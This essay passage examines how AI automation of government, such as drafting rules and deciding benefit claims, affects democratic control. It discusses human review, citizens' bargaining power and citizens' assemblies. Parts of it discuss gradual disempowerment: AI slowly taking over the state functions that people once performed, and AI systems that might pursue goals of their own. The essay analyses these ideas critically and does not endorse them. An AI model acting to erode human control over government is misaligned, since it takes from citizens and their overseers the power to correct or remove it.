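ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation had started using Google's Gemini models to draft regulations. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, and the department's top lawyer said that rules needed only to be "good enough". Agencies usually still have to publish a proposed rule, consider the public's comments and defend the final version in court. But if an agency also used software to sort the comments, officials could take a regulation from first draft to final text while reading little more than summaries.

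Another American tool recommended which regulations to abolish. The Department of Government Efficiency, a team that Trump set up to cut spending, hoped to use it to eliminate half of about 200,000 federal rules. In July 2025 The Washington Post reported that the housing department had used the tool on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks.

### Danaher's algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the Irish legal scholar John Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms organize the information behind decisions and limit how people can take part. People may still be involved, and Danaher describes their role with three terms borrowed from the debate about military drones. With a human *in the loop*, the system acts only on a person's command. With a human *on the loop*, it acts by itself but a person can override it. With a human *out of the loop*,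 it acts by itself and nobody can override it.

Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can participate in them and understand how officials reach them. Heavy reliance on algorithms makes both harder, so it threatens legitimacy even when the results are good. He compares this reliance to working in an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space. The workers know this is efficient but cannot find anything without the software.

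One objection is that people need to know only what a system is for, such as catching tax evaders. Danaher replies that a state that coerces people must let them examine the factors it uses against them. He accepts that algorithms may catch more tax evaders and be less prejudiced than officials, so he does not want to abolish them. But he doubts that human review would solve the problem, because some systems are too complex to review and only experts could review the others.

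Danaher's standard is very demanding. The tax code doesn't meet it either, since few taxpayers understand it, but Danaher replies that this is nothing to cherish. Popular control doesn't require citizens to follow every calculation, as long as someone they can remove from office can find out why the system refused an application and change how it treats later ones.

European law has long given people some protection against decisions that rest solely on automated processing. A company could get around this by having an employee approve whatever the software produced. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that harder by ruling that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

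### What one reviewer changes

Suppose a system decides 10,000 benefit applications and gets 500 wrong. An official reviews all 10,000 decisions, overrules the system 100 times, and is right in 60 of those cases.

| | Official agrees | Official overrules |
|---|---|---|
| System was right | 9,460 | 40 |
| System was wrong | 440 | 60 |

The official overrules the system 100 times, correcting 60 of its 500 errors and introducing 40 new ones, so 480 remain. If each application can only be approved or refused, the number of errors left is E − n(2p − 1), where E is the number of errors the system makes, n is the number of times the official overrules it, and p is the share of those reversals that are right. Overruling the system reduces errors only if more than half of the reversals are right.

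The official agreed with the system in 99% of the cases, so the system in effect settled them, although the department can truthfully say that a person had the final word on all of them. That percentage alone does not prove that the review is a formality, because the system was right 95% of the time and a perfect reviewer would have agreed with it that often. The official's failure to catch 440 of the 500 errors, or 88%, is more revealing. To discover this, the department would have to get other people to decide a random sample of the cases again without seeing the system's answers.

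Applicants may still be better off than before. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites an estimate that 44% of refusals of American food aid are incorrect. That figure covers only refusals, so it can't be compared directly with the 5% error rate in the example, but it shows how badly existing systems can perform. A government could make fewer mistakes even as voters lose influence over its decisions.

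Suppose voters then elect a minister who promises to be more generous in 1,000 borderline cases. If the minister tells the reviewer to be lenient, and the reviewer overrules the system twice as often, at most 100 more decisions change. Adjusting the system's threshold could change all 1,000. For voters, it matters more whether the minister controls that threshold than whether someone reviews each case.

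### Experiments with reviewers

In a 2025 experiment reported in *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 difficult questions about food aid. One group answered without help and got 49% right. The others saw suggestions that appeared to come from a chatbot, which the researchers had made between 53% and 100% accurate. Caseworkers who saw the most accurate suggestions averaged 76%, and those who saw the least accurate averaged 57%.

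The caseworkers accepted some bad advice and rejected some good advice. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two thirds. On hard questions, they scored 22% without help and still only 65% when every suggestion was correct. They normally advise applicants and don't decide claims, so government officials, who have more training in food aid, might do better.

A larger European experiment tested whether reviewers would catch discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI system. The professionals followed the advice 55% of the time, and they were as likely to follow the biased system as the fair one. Using the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025).

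Judges also overrule software often. *Man and machine* (2026) describes one study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time and another in which some judges did better than the algorithm. This counts against the view that people always defer to machines. Judges have more time per case, more status and more secure jobs than most benefits officials, which may be why they feel freer to disagree.

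Reviewers do better if they have to commit to an answer before seeing the software's, but they like this arrangement less, according to research cited in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026). It also takes longer, which reduces the savings that led the agency to buy the software. However, the agency would have a record of officials' initial answers, so it could see how often they changed their minds and whether they were right to.

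### What the earlier mechanisms predict

If people stop voting because government no longer seems to respond to them, automation should lower turnout further among the people it affects most. Governments often introduce new systems one region at a time, so researchers could test this by comparing turnout among benefit claimants in regions that have switched with turnout among similar claimants elsewhere. In a survey experiment, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) found that people who read about AI's efficiency trusted government more but felt that citizens had less control. The effect on turnout may still be small, since Kostelka and Blais found no detectable effect of globalization on turnout.

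Parties replaced volunteers with paid staff, and could now replace some of those staff with software. If they do, their spending on software should rise while volunteer numbers fall and members have less say over the programme. But cheap software should also help new parties. In the subsidy example, the Newcomers needed £0.4 million a year to employ eight organizers. If software could do much of that work, state funding would protect the established parties less.

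Software can also become a commitment that a new government inherits. In May 2022, with British inflation at about 9%, the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, said he could not easily raise benefits because many of the computer systems allowed only one change a year. Later that month he announced payments of £650 to about eight million households instead, so the old systems restricted his choice of method more than his ability to help. If automation makes such constraints tighter, more election promises will probably have to wait for a supplier to change the software. Language models might loosen the constraints, because officials can change instructions written in ordinary English more easily than decades-old code.

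A government may find it harder to take benefit decisions back from software than to take interest rates back from a central bank, because it can still hire economists but may have lost everyone who knew how to decide benefit cases. Sahoo (2026) predicts in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that officials will lose their expertise as software bypasses them, until people can still vote but can no longer challenge the decisions. Sahoo's estimate that this could become irreversible within 15 to 20 years comes from a simulation, not from observing governments. An agency could test its dependence by switching the system off for a day and checking how well staff decide cases without it. Dependence is not inevitable. Use of a caseworker chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week trial in Los Angeles, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the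 Helpers*.

Crouch's account of outsourcing suggests that suppliers will gain influence over policy. The clearest sign would be a jump in an agency's refusals on the day a company updates its model, with no change in the law. Diez (2026), in *Frontier Politics*, writes that AI companies already act almost like states but without democratic oversight. That overstates their independence, since the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. But any agency that relied on those models would have lost them, so a government may hesitate to punish a company whose software it depends on.

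Officials who approve automated decisions could end up like monarchs who sign bills, with a right to refuse that they hardly dare to use. If this happens, officials would probably overrule the software less each year even though applicants win just as many appeals. An agency could test for this by adding deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue and counting how many its officials catch. A public register of algorithms describes one tool, Avola, as leaving the final decision to caseworkers. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers may see the tool as simply applying the law.

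### How software differs from an official

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a single faulty rule to a huge number of cases. From 2015 the government used tax records to look for people who had received too much in benefits, and often assumed that they had earned their yearly income evenly. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job. Robodebt would treat them as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the months when they had no income and rightly claimed benefits. The scheme demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, whereas an official who made the same mistake would have affected only the cases they handled.

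Frontline staff warned their managers about Robodebt, but the scheme continued. Officials can also refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. Software has no conscience and no career to protect. An AI model may refuse some requests, but the company that trained it strongly influences which ones.

A minister can question an official, but the company may also own the model and keep its workings secret. The government then has to rely on the company's account of its work, as it did with electronic tagging.

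In other ways, software should be easier to control than an official. An auditor can run the same 10,000 applications through it twice, changing only the applicants' names, and see whether the results differ. That test wouldn't work on an official, who would remember the cases. Software can also keep a complete record of its inputs and outputs. When a minister changes policy, the software's instructions can be changed overnight, whereas thousands of officials would need retraining. If the system performs badly, the government can replace it without a dismissal hearing, provided the contract allows this and another supplier can take over.

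The errors in Australia's Robodebt scheme were easier to correct in one respect, because it used the same method so often. Once the government accepted in 2019 that averaging income was not a lawful basis for a debt, it could identify the people it had wrongly charged, and it agreed to repay more than A$700 million. If thousands of officials had each made their own mistakes, investigators would have had to reopen the cases one by one.

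These advantages go to whoever controls the settings. If a minister controls them, answers to parliament and has to publish any changes, voters could have more influence than they had over the Dutch grants officials. But a minister who can secretly change every decision in the country also avoids the resistance that officials sometimes put up. Governments would then depend less on their employees, which is part of what Jan Kulveit and colleagues called gradual disempowerment.

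### Lepore's artificial state

The Harvard historian Jill Lepore gives a much darker account in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026). She defines the artificial state as "the rule of humans by machines manufactured by corporations", as Szalai (2026) reports in *Rule by automation*, a review for The New York Times. In Lepore's history, it grew out of a sensible wish to make government more efficient. Governments counted people in a census, then gave them identification numbers, and eventually relied on data to predict what they would do. Monarchs claimed an authority that their subjects could not question because it came from God. Lepore thinks algorithms restore that kind of mystery, since machines supposedly know what people cannot.

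Lepore is also concerned with how people form opinions before they vote. According to Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of ‘the artificial state’*, she called 2026 the year of "the first AI election", with voters asking chatbots whom to support and campaigns using AI to write targeted messages. This would weaken the first link in the chain of control, where citizens work out what they want, whereas automated benefit decisions affect administration.

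Szalai admires Lepore's book but finds its picture of democracy sentimental. Lepore writes of the quavering voice and the sweating raised hand, but Szalai points out that a badly paid worker rushing to vote before the polls close is probably thinking of neither. Lepore also makes much of Elon Musk's misreading of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, but Szalai doubts that the technology billionaires would behave better if they read science fiction more carefully.

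Another problem with Lepore's definition is that it puts corporations in charge. The Dutch government designed its grants system for its own purposes, and Australian officials, not a technology company, chose Robodebt's faulty rule. A state can use machines to escape control by its citizens without handing power to a company. Lepore does not think the artificial state is inevitable, and points to the growing backlash against technology. The November votes against data centers support her view.

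### The November 2026 dispute

Some people at AI companies think governments should eventually give AI authority over much more than benefit claims. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios article (Mills, 25 November 2026), reported that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to give authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people, and thought that in many cases it should. They reason that if AI could prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it would lead to deaths. The article also cited a February interview in which Amodei said people would want to hand decisions to AI when lives or safety were at stake. He had also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if they made them worse.

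Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the idea of gradually handing over society's future "terrible" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

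He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). The accusation has some merit, since the companies all sell software that does more and more work without supervision, and Altman's stated position is close to Amodei's.

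Amodei's distinction works well for a cancer drug, which regulators can test before anyone sells it, but less well in a benefits office. Software that handles one housing claim from start to finish is completing a task, but if it handles every claim in the country, whoever sets its threshold is making housing policy. An elected minister could set that threshold and publish it, or leave it to the supplier. In both cases the executives could truthfully say that AI was only completing tasks.

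## When the state needs its citizens less

A government that uses software to administer benefits needs fewer officials, so it has less reason to worry that they will refuse an order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to everything governments need from people. It argues that states have served their citizens partly because voters could remove politicians, but also because states needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who could all bargain. If AI meets those needs instead, people may gradually lose their influence over the state, without a coup and while elections continue.

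### What governments need people for

A government that relies on taxes on wages gains when its people are healthy, educated and employed. If most of its revenue came from AI companies' profits, it would have less financial reason to pay for schools.

Governments also need people to enforce their decisions. They have to avoid enraging the population from which they recruit soldiers and police, and some of those recruits may disobey anyway. In August 1991 a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Automated weapons would have carried out the order unless someone had designed them not to. Surveillance software could also help a government break up protests before they grow.

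Kulveit and colleagues think governments will automate anyway, because software is cheaper than officials and a country that relies on people may fall behind its rivals. In their milder scenario, crime falls and public services improve, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. Democratic processes "might persist formally but become less meaningful". In the more extreme scenario, the state treats its citizens as a nuisance, and people may struggle to keep even basic freedoms.

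The milder scenario sounds like Crouch's post-democracy, except that Crouch's elites still need the ordinary people they have stopped listening to. In late 1995, French rail workers stopped the trains for about three weeks, and the government dropped its plan to cut public employees' pensions. The strikers won without an election by withholding their labour, much as investors can apply pressure by withholding their money. A strike by train drivers would achieve little if trains were automated.

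A country that is post-democratic in Crouch's sense can therefore recover, because its citizens still have bargaining power. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI could take away that power too.

### When revolt pays

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson gave the best-known formal account of this bargaining in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). They argued that European elites gave poorer people the vote to prevent revolution.

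In a much simplified version, a country of 100 people has a total income of 100. Ninety are poor and earn 0.5 each, and the ten rich share the remaining 55. If the poor revolt, they take everything, but the fighting destroys a share μ of total income. Each poor person then gets (1 − μ) × 100/90.

If μ is 0.3, each poor person would get 0.78 by revolting, more than their current 0.5, so the rich have to concede something. Raising every poor person's income to 0.78 would cost the rich 25 of their 55, but a revolution would cost them all of it. If μ is 0.6, revolting would leave each poor person with only 0.44, so the rich don't have to concede anything. The poor would be equally well off with or without a revolution if μ were 0.55.

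The rich could offer the poor money instead of the vote, but they would have no reason to keep paying once the protests ended. The poor know this, so they don't believe the promise. The vote is more convincing because it lets the poor set taxes themselves in later years. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), by Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen, supports this account. Between 1820 and 1938, European governments were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions in other countries had made the threat of revolt seem real.

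AI could change several numbers in this example at once.

| Change | Poor person's income after a revolt | Income without one | Must the rich concede? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with μ at 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Revolt becomes more destructive, with μ at 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.5 | No |
| μ is 0.3, but revolts succeed only 60% of the time and failure leaves the poor with nothing | 0.47 on average | 0.5 | No |
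| μ is 0.6, and automation cuts poor people's income to 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.3 | Yes |
| μ is 0.6, and total income grows to 1,000 but the poor still have 0.5 | 4.44 | 0.5 | Yes |

Kulveit and colleagues fear the second and third changes, since automated police and armies would make revolts costlier and less likely to succeed. But the last two rows weaken their argument. If AI makes a country much richer and the poor get none of the gains, they have more reason to revolt. In the last row, the rich are safe only if a revolt would destroy more than 95% of the country's income or is very unlikely to succeed. Citizens therefore lose their leverage only if AI improves repression enough to outweigh the added incentive to revolt that inequality creates.

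The model also starts with rulers who have not yet shared power. In a country where everyone can already vote, someone would have to abolish elections or make them meaningless. Von Knebel (2025), in *When We Are No Longer Needed*, argues that technology billionaires may come to want this, because rising inequality gives them more to lose from redistribution and automation reduces their need for educated workers. That is a reason to worry about their motives, but to succeed they would also have to agree among themselves and overcome courts, armies and voters that still have power.

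### Taxpayers and soldiers in history

In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that rulers who needed money for wars had to bargain with the people who had it. William III's dealings with the English Parliament are a good example. Margaret Levi argued in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) that governments cannot afford to force everyone to pay, so they rely on taxpayers who comply because they believe the government will keep its promises and other people are paying too.

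French kings taxed their subjects for 175 years without summoning the Estates-General, the country's representative assembly. Louis XVI called it in 1789 only because he was nearly bankrupt. A ruler's need for revenue evidently gives taxpayers power only when he cannot get the money without their consent. In *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004), the political scientist Michael Ross found something similar across 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Governments tended to become more democratic when taxes rose relative to the services people got in return, but not when taxes took a larger share of income.

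The evidence on soldiers is also mixed. John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth argue in *Forged Through Fire* (2016) that elites conceded the vote most readily when they needed mass armies. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, and the United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting teenagers for Vietnam. But Prussia had universal conscription from 1814 and kept a voting system that heavily favored the rich until 1918, and New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without requiring them to fight.

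Britain's last conscripts left the army in 1963 and the United States stopped drafting men in 1973, but neither country took the vote away from anyone. This suggests that keeping the vote did not depend on military need, though that need may have helped people win it. Defenders of the disempowerment argument can reply that both governments still needed workers and taxpayers. No democracy has yet been able to do without its citizens as soldiers, workers and taxpayers all at once.

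### How much revenue comes from work

Rich countries are far from that point. According to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025), social security contributions made up 25.5% of tax revenue in the average member country in 2023, personal income tax 23.7%, and corporate taxes 11.9%. Employees' earnings were the largest source of income tax in all 29 countries for which the OECD (2025) separated it by source, and supplied between 60% and 80% of it in 15. At those proportions, social security contributions and income tax on earnings would together come to roughly 40% to 45% of all revenue. Governments also tax goods that workers buy with their wages.

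Governments have recently taxed work more heavily. In 2025 the gap between what employers pay for labour and what workers take home, after cash benefits, was at its highest since 2018 for all eight kinds of household that the OECD (2026) tracks. However, the OECD (2025) reported that in most countries employees' earnings supplied a smaller share of income tax in 2023 than in 2011, while capital and self-employment supplied more. This is a small sign of change in the other direction, but the shift began long before AI could do much office work.

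ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favors new technology, argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that the tax base would erode only if labour's share of income fell dramatically for many years. It considers this very unlikely because displaced workers usually find other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that American workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century, which supports ITIF's view. But they argue that earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex work, whereas AI could eventually do the complex work too.

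*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* models how a fall in labour's share of income would affect government budgets. Suppose a country taxes labour income at 35% and capital income at 20%, and labour's share falls from 60% to 40%.

| | Labour's share is 60% | Labour's share is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from labour | 21% of national income | 14% |
| Revenue from capital | 8% | 12% |
| Total | 29% | 26% |
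| Part of the total that comes from labour | 72% | 54% |

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) finds that the government then runs a larger deficit unless public services take up a smaller share of the economy. Raising the tax rate on capital from 20% to 25% would restore the lost revenue, but only 48% of total revenue would then come from labour. A government can thus solve its budget problem by becoming less dependent on its people's work.

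### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares a government that needs its citizens less to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. They argue that powerful organizations look after people because people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. Oil weakens the first reason, because a ruler who can sell oil gains little from a well-educated public. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, since it can also replace the people who run the oil wells, the army and the ministries, and unlike oil it will not run out.

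They suggest watching where governments get their money. By their figures, natural resources supply about 30% of state revenue in Norway, a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They say the curse is taking hold if the share of revenue that rich countries collect from AI companies approaches these levels.

Researchers disagree about whether oil makes governments less democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Ross found that countries that depended on oil exports were less democratic than otherwise similar countries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such countries may have been undemocratic before they found oil. They compared each country with its own past, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make countries more authoritarian.

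Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil had made dictatorships less likely to become democratic, but only since about 1980. Before the 1970s, foreign companies took most of the profits in many oil countries. Then governments nationalized the industry and took the money themselves. The finding reconciles much of the evidence, but it deserves some caution because it appears only when the data are split at a particular date. It also suggests that AI wealth would free a government from depending on its taxpayers only if the government collected that wealth, and that AI companies would gain the independence instead if they kept most of the profits.

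Oil wealth does not always leave a country's people poor. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for a tax on AI use, says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about the last two. Drago and Laine are more careful, quoting a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the early 1970s, and both later earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. By 2010, child mortality had fallen from 159 deaths per thousand births to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

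Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to how rulers judge the threats to their power. Oman's sultan faced a serious rebellion in the south until 1975, so he had reason to win people over. His response fits the revolt model better than the idea that rulers neglect people they cannot tax. But Omanis got better hospitals without gaining the power to replace the sultan, so a later ruler could close the hospitals if AI made rebellion hopeless.

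### Norway and the pensioners

Norway is the strongest counterexample to the intelligence curse. It gets much of its revenue from oil and gas, yet remains one of the world's most democratic countries. According to VoxEU's *Norway's wealth not just oil*, Norwegian law made the oil common property before production began, and the state has taken about 80% of the profits above normal returns. The state puts most of the money in a fund for the future.

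Norway already had a stable democracy and a capable civil service when it found oil in 1969. Today's rich democracies would also have their institutions in place before AI wealth arrived, so Norway may be a better guide to their future than Saudi Arabia. Ross's evidence supports this, since it shows mainly that oil helps dictators survive, not that it turns rich democracies into dictatorships. However, the Norwegian state still needs its people. Most of them work and pay high taxes, and many young people do military service. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can handle a large income from something other than work, but not what happens when work hardly matters.

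Pensioners are a counterexample in almost every rich country. Governments treat them well even though most no longer work and none will be drafted. In most years since 2011, Britain has raised its state pension by the highest of wage growth, inflation and 2.5%. Politicians keep this expensive policy because pensioners vote in large numbers.

A defender of Kulveit and colleagues can answer that pensioners depend on everyone else. Their votes have force because soldiers, officials and taxpayers accept election results, and younger people support generous pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves. If nobody's work mattered, no group would be left to protect the others. This reply is fair, but it means accepting that people can have political power without being productive, as long as those who control the state's force obey the winners of elections.

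### Who would lose power

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that ordinary people could lose influence, but doubts that everyone would. Even if wages disappeared, income would still go to the people who owned the companies and machines. Presidents and chief executives would also have AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control. Davidson therefore expects power to end up with a small number of people, unless the AI systems pursue goals of their own. He also thinks people will have time to respond, because the problem would develop gradually.

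This is little comfort to anyone who cares about popular control. If a few dozen people control the economy and the army, the public has lost control whether or not those few still control the machines. A formal title wouldn't guarantee that they do. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King does not decide what it collects. Davidson's point about time is stronger, though it assumes that the people who notice the problem still have the power to fix it.

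*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, answers that the remedies are political, since people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. That answer assumes that governments will still have to act on how people vote. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this, though they also expect people to keep voting.

Other critics think the argument exaggerates how much control people have now. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* points out that even a majority of citizens cannot reliably make a particular company switch off a data center. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether today's institutions serve people as well as the argument assumes. If these critics are right, AI would take away less than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. But the ability to strike or disobey matters most to people whose votes already count for little, so people's limited control today is also a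 reason for concern.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people who hand decisions to AI have not necessarily lost power permanently, because they may still be able to take the decisions back. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must also explain why every realistic way of recovering control would fail. Kulveit and colleagues explain how several of these ways could weaken, but they do not show that all of them would.

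Jedlička (2026) makes the most detailed criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* He objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse, but leave out the protests, strikes and new laws that could slow or reverse society's slide towards catastrophe. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently and protect workers to different degrees. This would make a worldwide loss of power less likely than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

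Jedlička's historical examples are less encouraging than his argument. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, faced thousands of troops. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed. His better example is the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. The studios still needed people to write scripts, so the writers could bargain. Workers who wait until AI can replace them will have much less bargaining power.

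## Proposals to restore popular control and how trials of them went

Losing the power to strike would matter less if citizens had other ways to control their government. John Keane and Pierre Rosanvallon think they do, through what Keane calls monitory democracy and Rosanvallon calls counter-democracy. In *Monitory Democracy Springs Up Wherever There Are Abuses Of Power* (2023), Keane's examples range from truth commissions to South Korean engineering students who check whether bridges are safe. He thinks elections and parties still matter but no longer drive politics. In *Counter-Democracy*, Rosanvallon describes organized distrust as something that supports elections.

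### What watchdogs can decide

In *Counter-Democracy*, Rosanvallon acknowledges that distrust has limits, because people can unite to block a plan without the agreement they would need to carry one out. In late 2018 France's yellow vest protesters blocked roads over a rise in fuel tax, and the government cancelled it within weeks. But the protesters also wanted lower taxes, better services and higher pensions, and they had no organization that could bargain over which should come first. Crouch warned of a "negative activism of blame and complaint". *Britain is mired in democratic crisis* (Chakrabortty, 2019) applied that phrase to Britain before Brexit.

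Most of the bodies Keane lists can only investigate and publicize, but a few let people make decisions. German workers elect up to half the members of large companies' supervisory boards. In 1989 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre began letting residents choose how to spend part of its budget, though a mayor suspended the process in 2017.

Watching and blocking government decisions also favors people with time, money and expertise. A retired lawyer can take a planning decision to court more easily than a night-shift cleaner can, although each has one vote. In *Media Decadence and Democracy*, a lecture to Australia's Senate, Keane (2009) accepted that monitory democracy is unequal and that the powerful can often ignore a campaign or wait for it to end. He and Rosanvallon show that citizens are not passive, but watching and blocking rarely gets a new policy adopted.

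### Ireland's assembly on abortion

Citizens' assemblies do some of the work that parties used to do when they turned citizens' wishes into programmes. Organizers choose members by lot so that they roughly resemble the population, let them question experts, and ask them to vote on recommendations.

Ireland's constitution had banned nearly all abortions since 1983, and the large parties were too divided to address the subject. In 2016 the government appointed a judge to chair an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens, who met over five weekends. In the final votes, 87% said that the ban should not stay as it was, according to 98FM's *Citizen’s Assembly Publishes Final Abortion Report*. The Irish Post reported that 64% favored allowing abortion for any reason. A parliamentary committee studied the recommendations and in December 2017 called for a referendum, according to the Council of Europe.

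In May 2018, 66% of voters chose to remove the ban, on a turnout of 64%. Parliament then legalized abortion on request up to twelve weeks. The assembly's vote was very close to the public's, but it probably changed few minds, since about three quarters of voters told exit pollsters they had always known how they would vote. Its main effect was to show politicians that a change they had considered dangerous was popular.

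A later Irish assembly, on gender equality, proposed changes to what the constitution says about families and care. The government put its own versions to voters in March 2024, with weaker wording on care than the assembly had wanted. Voters rejected the family amendment by 68% to 32% and the care amendment by 74% to 26%, which suggests that an assembly's approval does not carry over to wording the government writes later.

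### France's disputed count

President Emmanuel Macron responded to the yellow vests by convening 150 citizens, also chosen by lot, to propose fair ways of cutting France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. They delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron rejected three and promised to submit the other 146 "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to put them directly into regulations.

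Sources disagree on how many of the convention's proposals the government adopted. By February 2021 the government said it had carried out 75 and was working on 71 (Natura Sciences, 2021). A few months later, *An Analysis of the Climate Bill*, by Foulon and Delage, two analysts at a climate consultancy, found only 18 adopted unchanged. The campaign group European Alternatives counted 15. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) has the longest follow-up, tracing what had become of the proposals five years on.

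| Who counted | Adopted as proposed | Changed, partial or under way | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government, February 2021 | 75 | 71 | 3 |
| Foulon and Delage, 2021 | 18 | 105 | 26 |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

Most of the disagreement is over proposals counted as partially adopted. The convention wanted to ban domestic flights where a train took less than four hours, and the government set the limit at two and a half. That counts as partial adoption, but the ban covered only three routes when it took effect in 2023. Simple counts also give a small change in packaging rules the same weight as compulsory home insulation.

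The convention's members rated the government's use of their proposals 3.3 out of 10, but still rated citizens' conventions 7.7 as a way to improve French democracy. Averchenkova and colleagues are less critical of the government than most commentators who faulted it. They found that the convention brought some proposals into political debate for the first time, but also that the government preferred incentives to regulation. The citizens thus influenced what politicians discussed, while the choice of which proposals to accept stayed with politicians.

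### A permanent council in East Belgium

East Belgium, a German-speaking region of about 80,000 people, tried to make proposals harder to ignore. In 2019 its parliament set up a permanent council of citizens drawn by lot. The council chooses the subjects that temporary assemblies discuss, so the government cannot restrict the agenda to convenient questions. Politicians must debate each assembly's recommendations with its members and give reasons for any they reject. *The Ostbelgien Model* describes the council as the first such body with a permanent link to a legislature, and counts six assemblies in its first five years.

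According to Carnegie UK (2026), the dialogue's results include a ban on smartphones in schools, which began in 2025. In *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, Anna Stuers, the council's secretary, says that members felt politicians took them seriously and that the reasons for rejections were "transparent, detailed and comprehensible". She works for the scheme, so this is not independent evidence. The region is tiny, and its parliament controls schools and social care but not interest rates or taxes on capital. Nobody has shown that the model would work where large companies or creditors had a lot to lose.

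### Lafont's objection

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues against giving an assembly the power to decide, because everyone else would have to defer blindly to people they did not choose and cannot remove. Most complaints about the French convention assume instead that politicians should have obeyed it.

Defenders reply that assembly members resemble the public. Lafont answers that they do so only when they arrive. The assembly is meant to change their minds through months of evidence and argument, and once it does, their opinions are no longer those of people who stayed at home. The French convention proposed lowering the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometres an hour, which about three quarters of the public opposed. Macron rejected this proposal, among others, and in doing so was more responsive to public opinion on the speed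 limit than the convention was.

People also defer to parliaments, but they can vote a parliament out, whereas members of a citizens' assembly go home when it finishes. Lafont would keep assemblies to inform public debate, challenge majorities and draw attention to neglected issues. Ireland's abortion assembly largely meets her objection because every voter could accept or reject its main result. A referendum on each of the French proposals would have been impractical, but France could have voted on a few major ones. Macron promised a referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution, then dropped it in 2021 when the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording.

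### Compulsory votes and campaign vouchers

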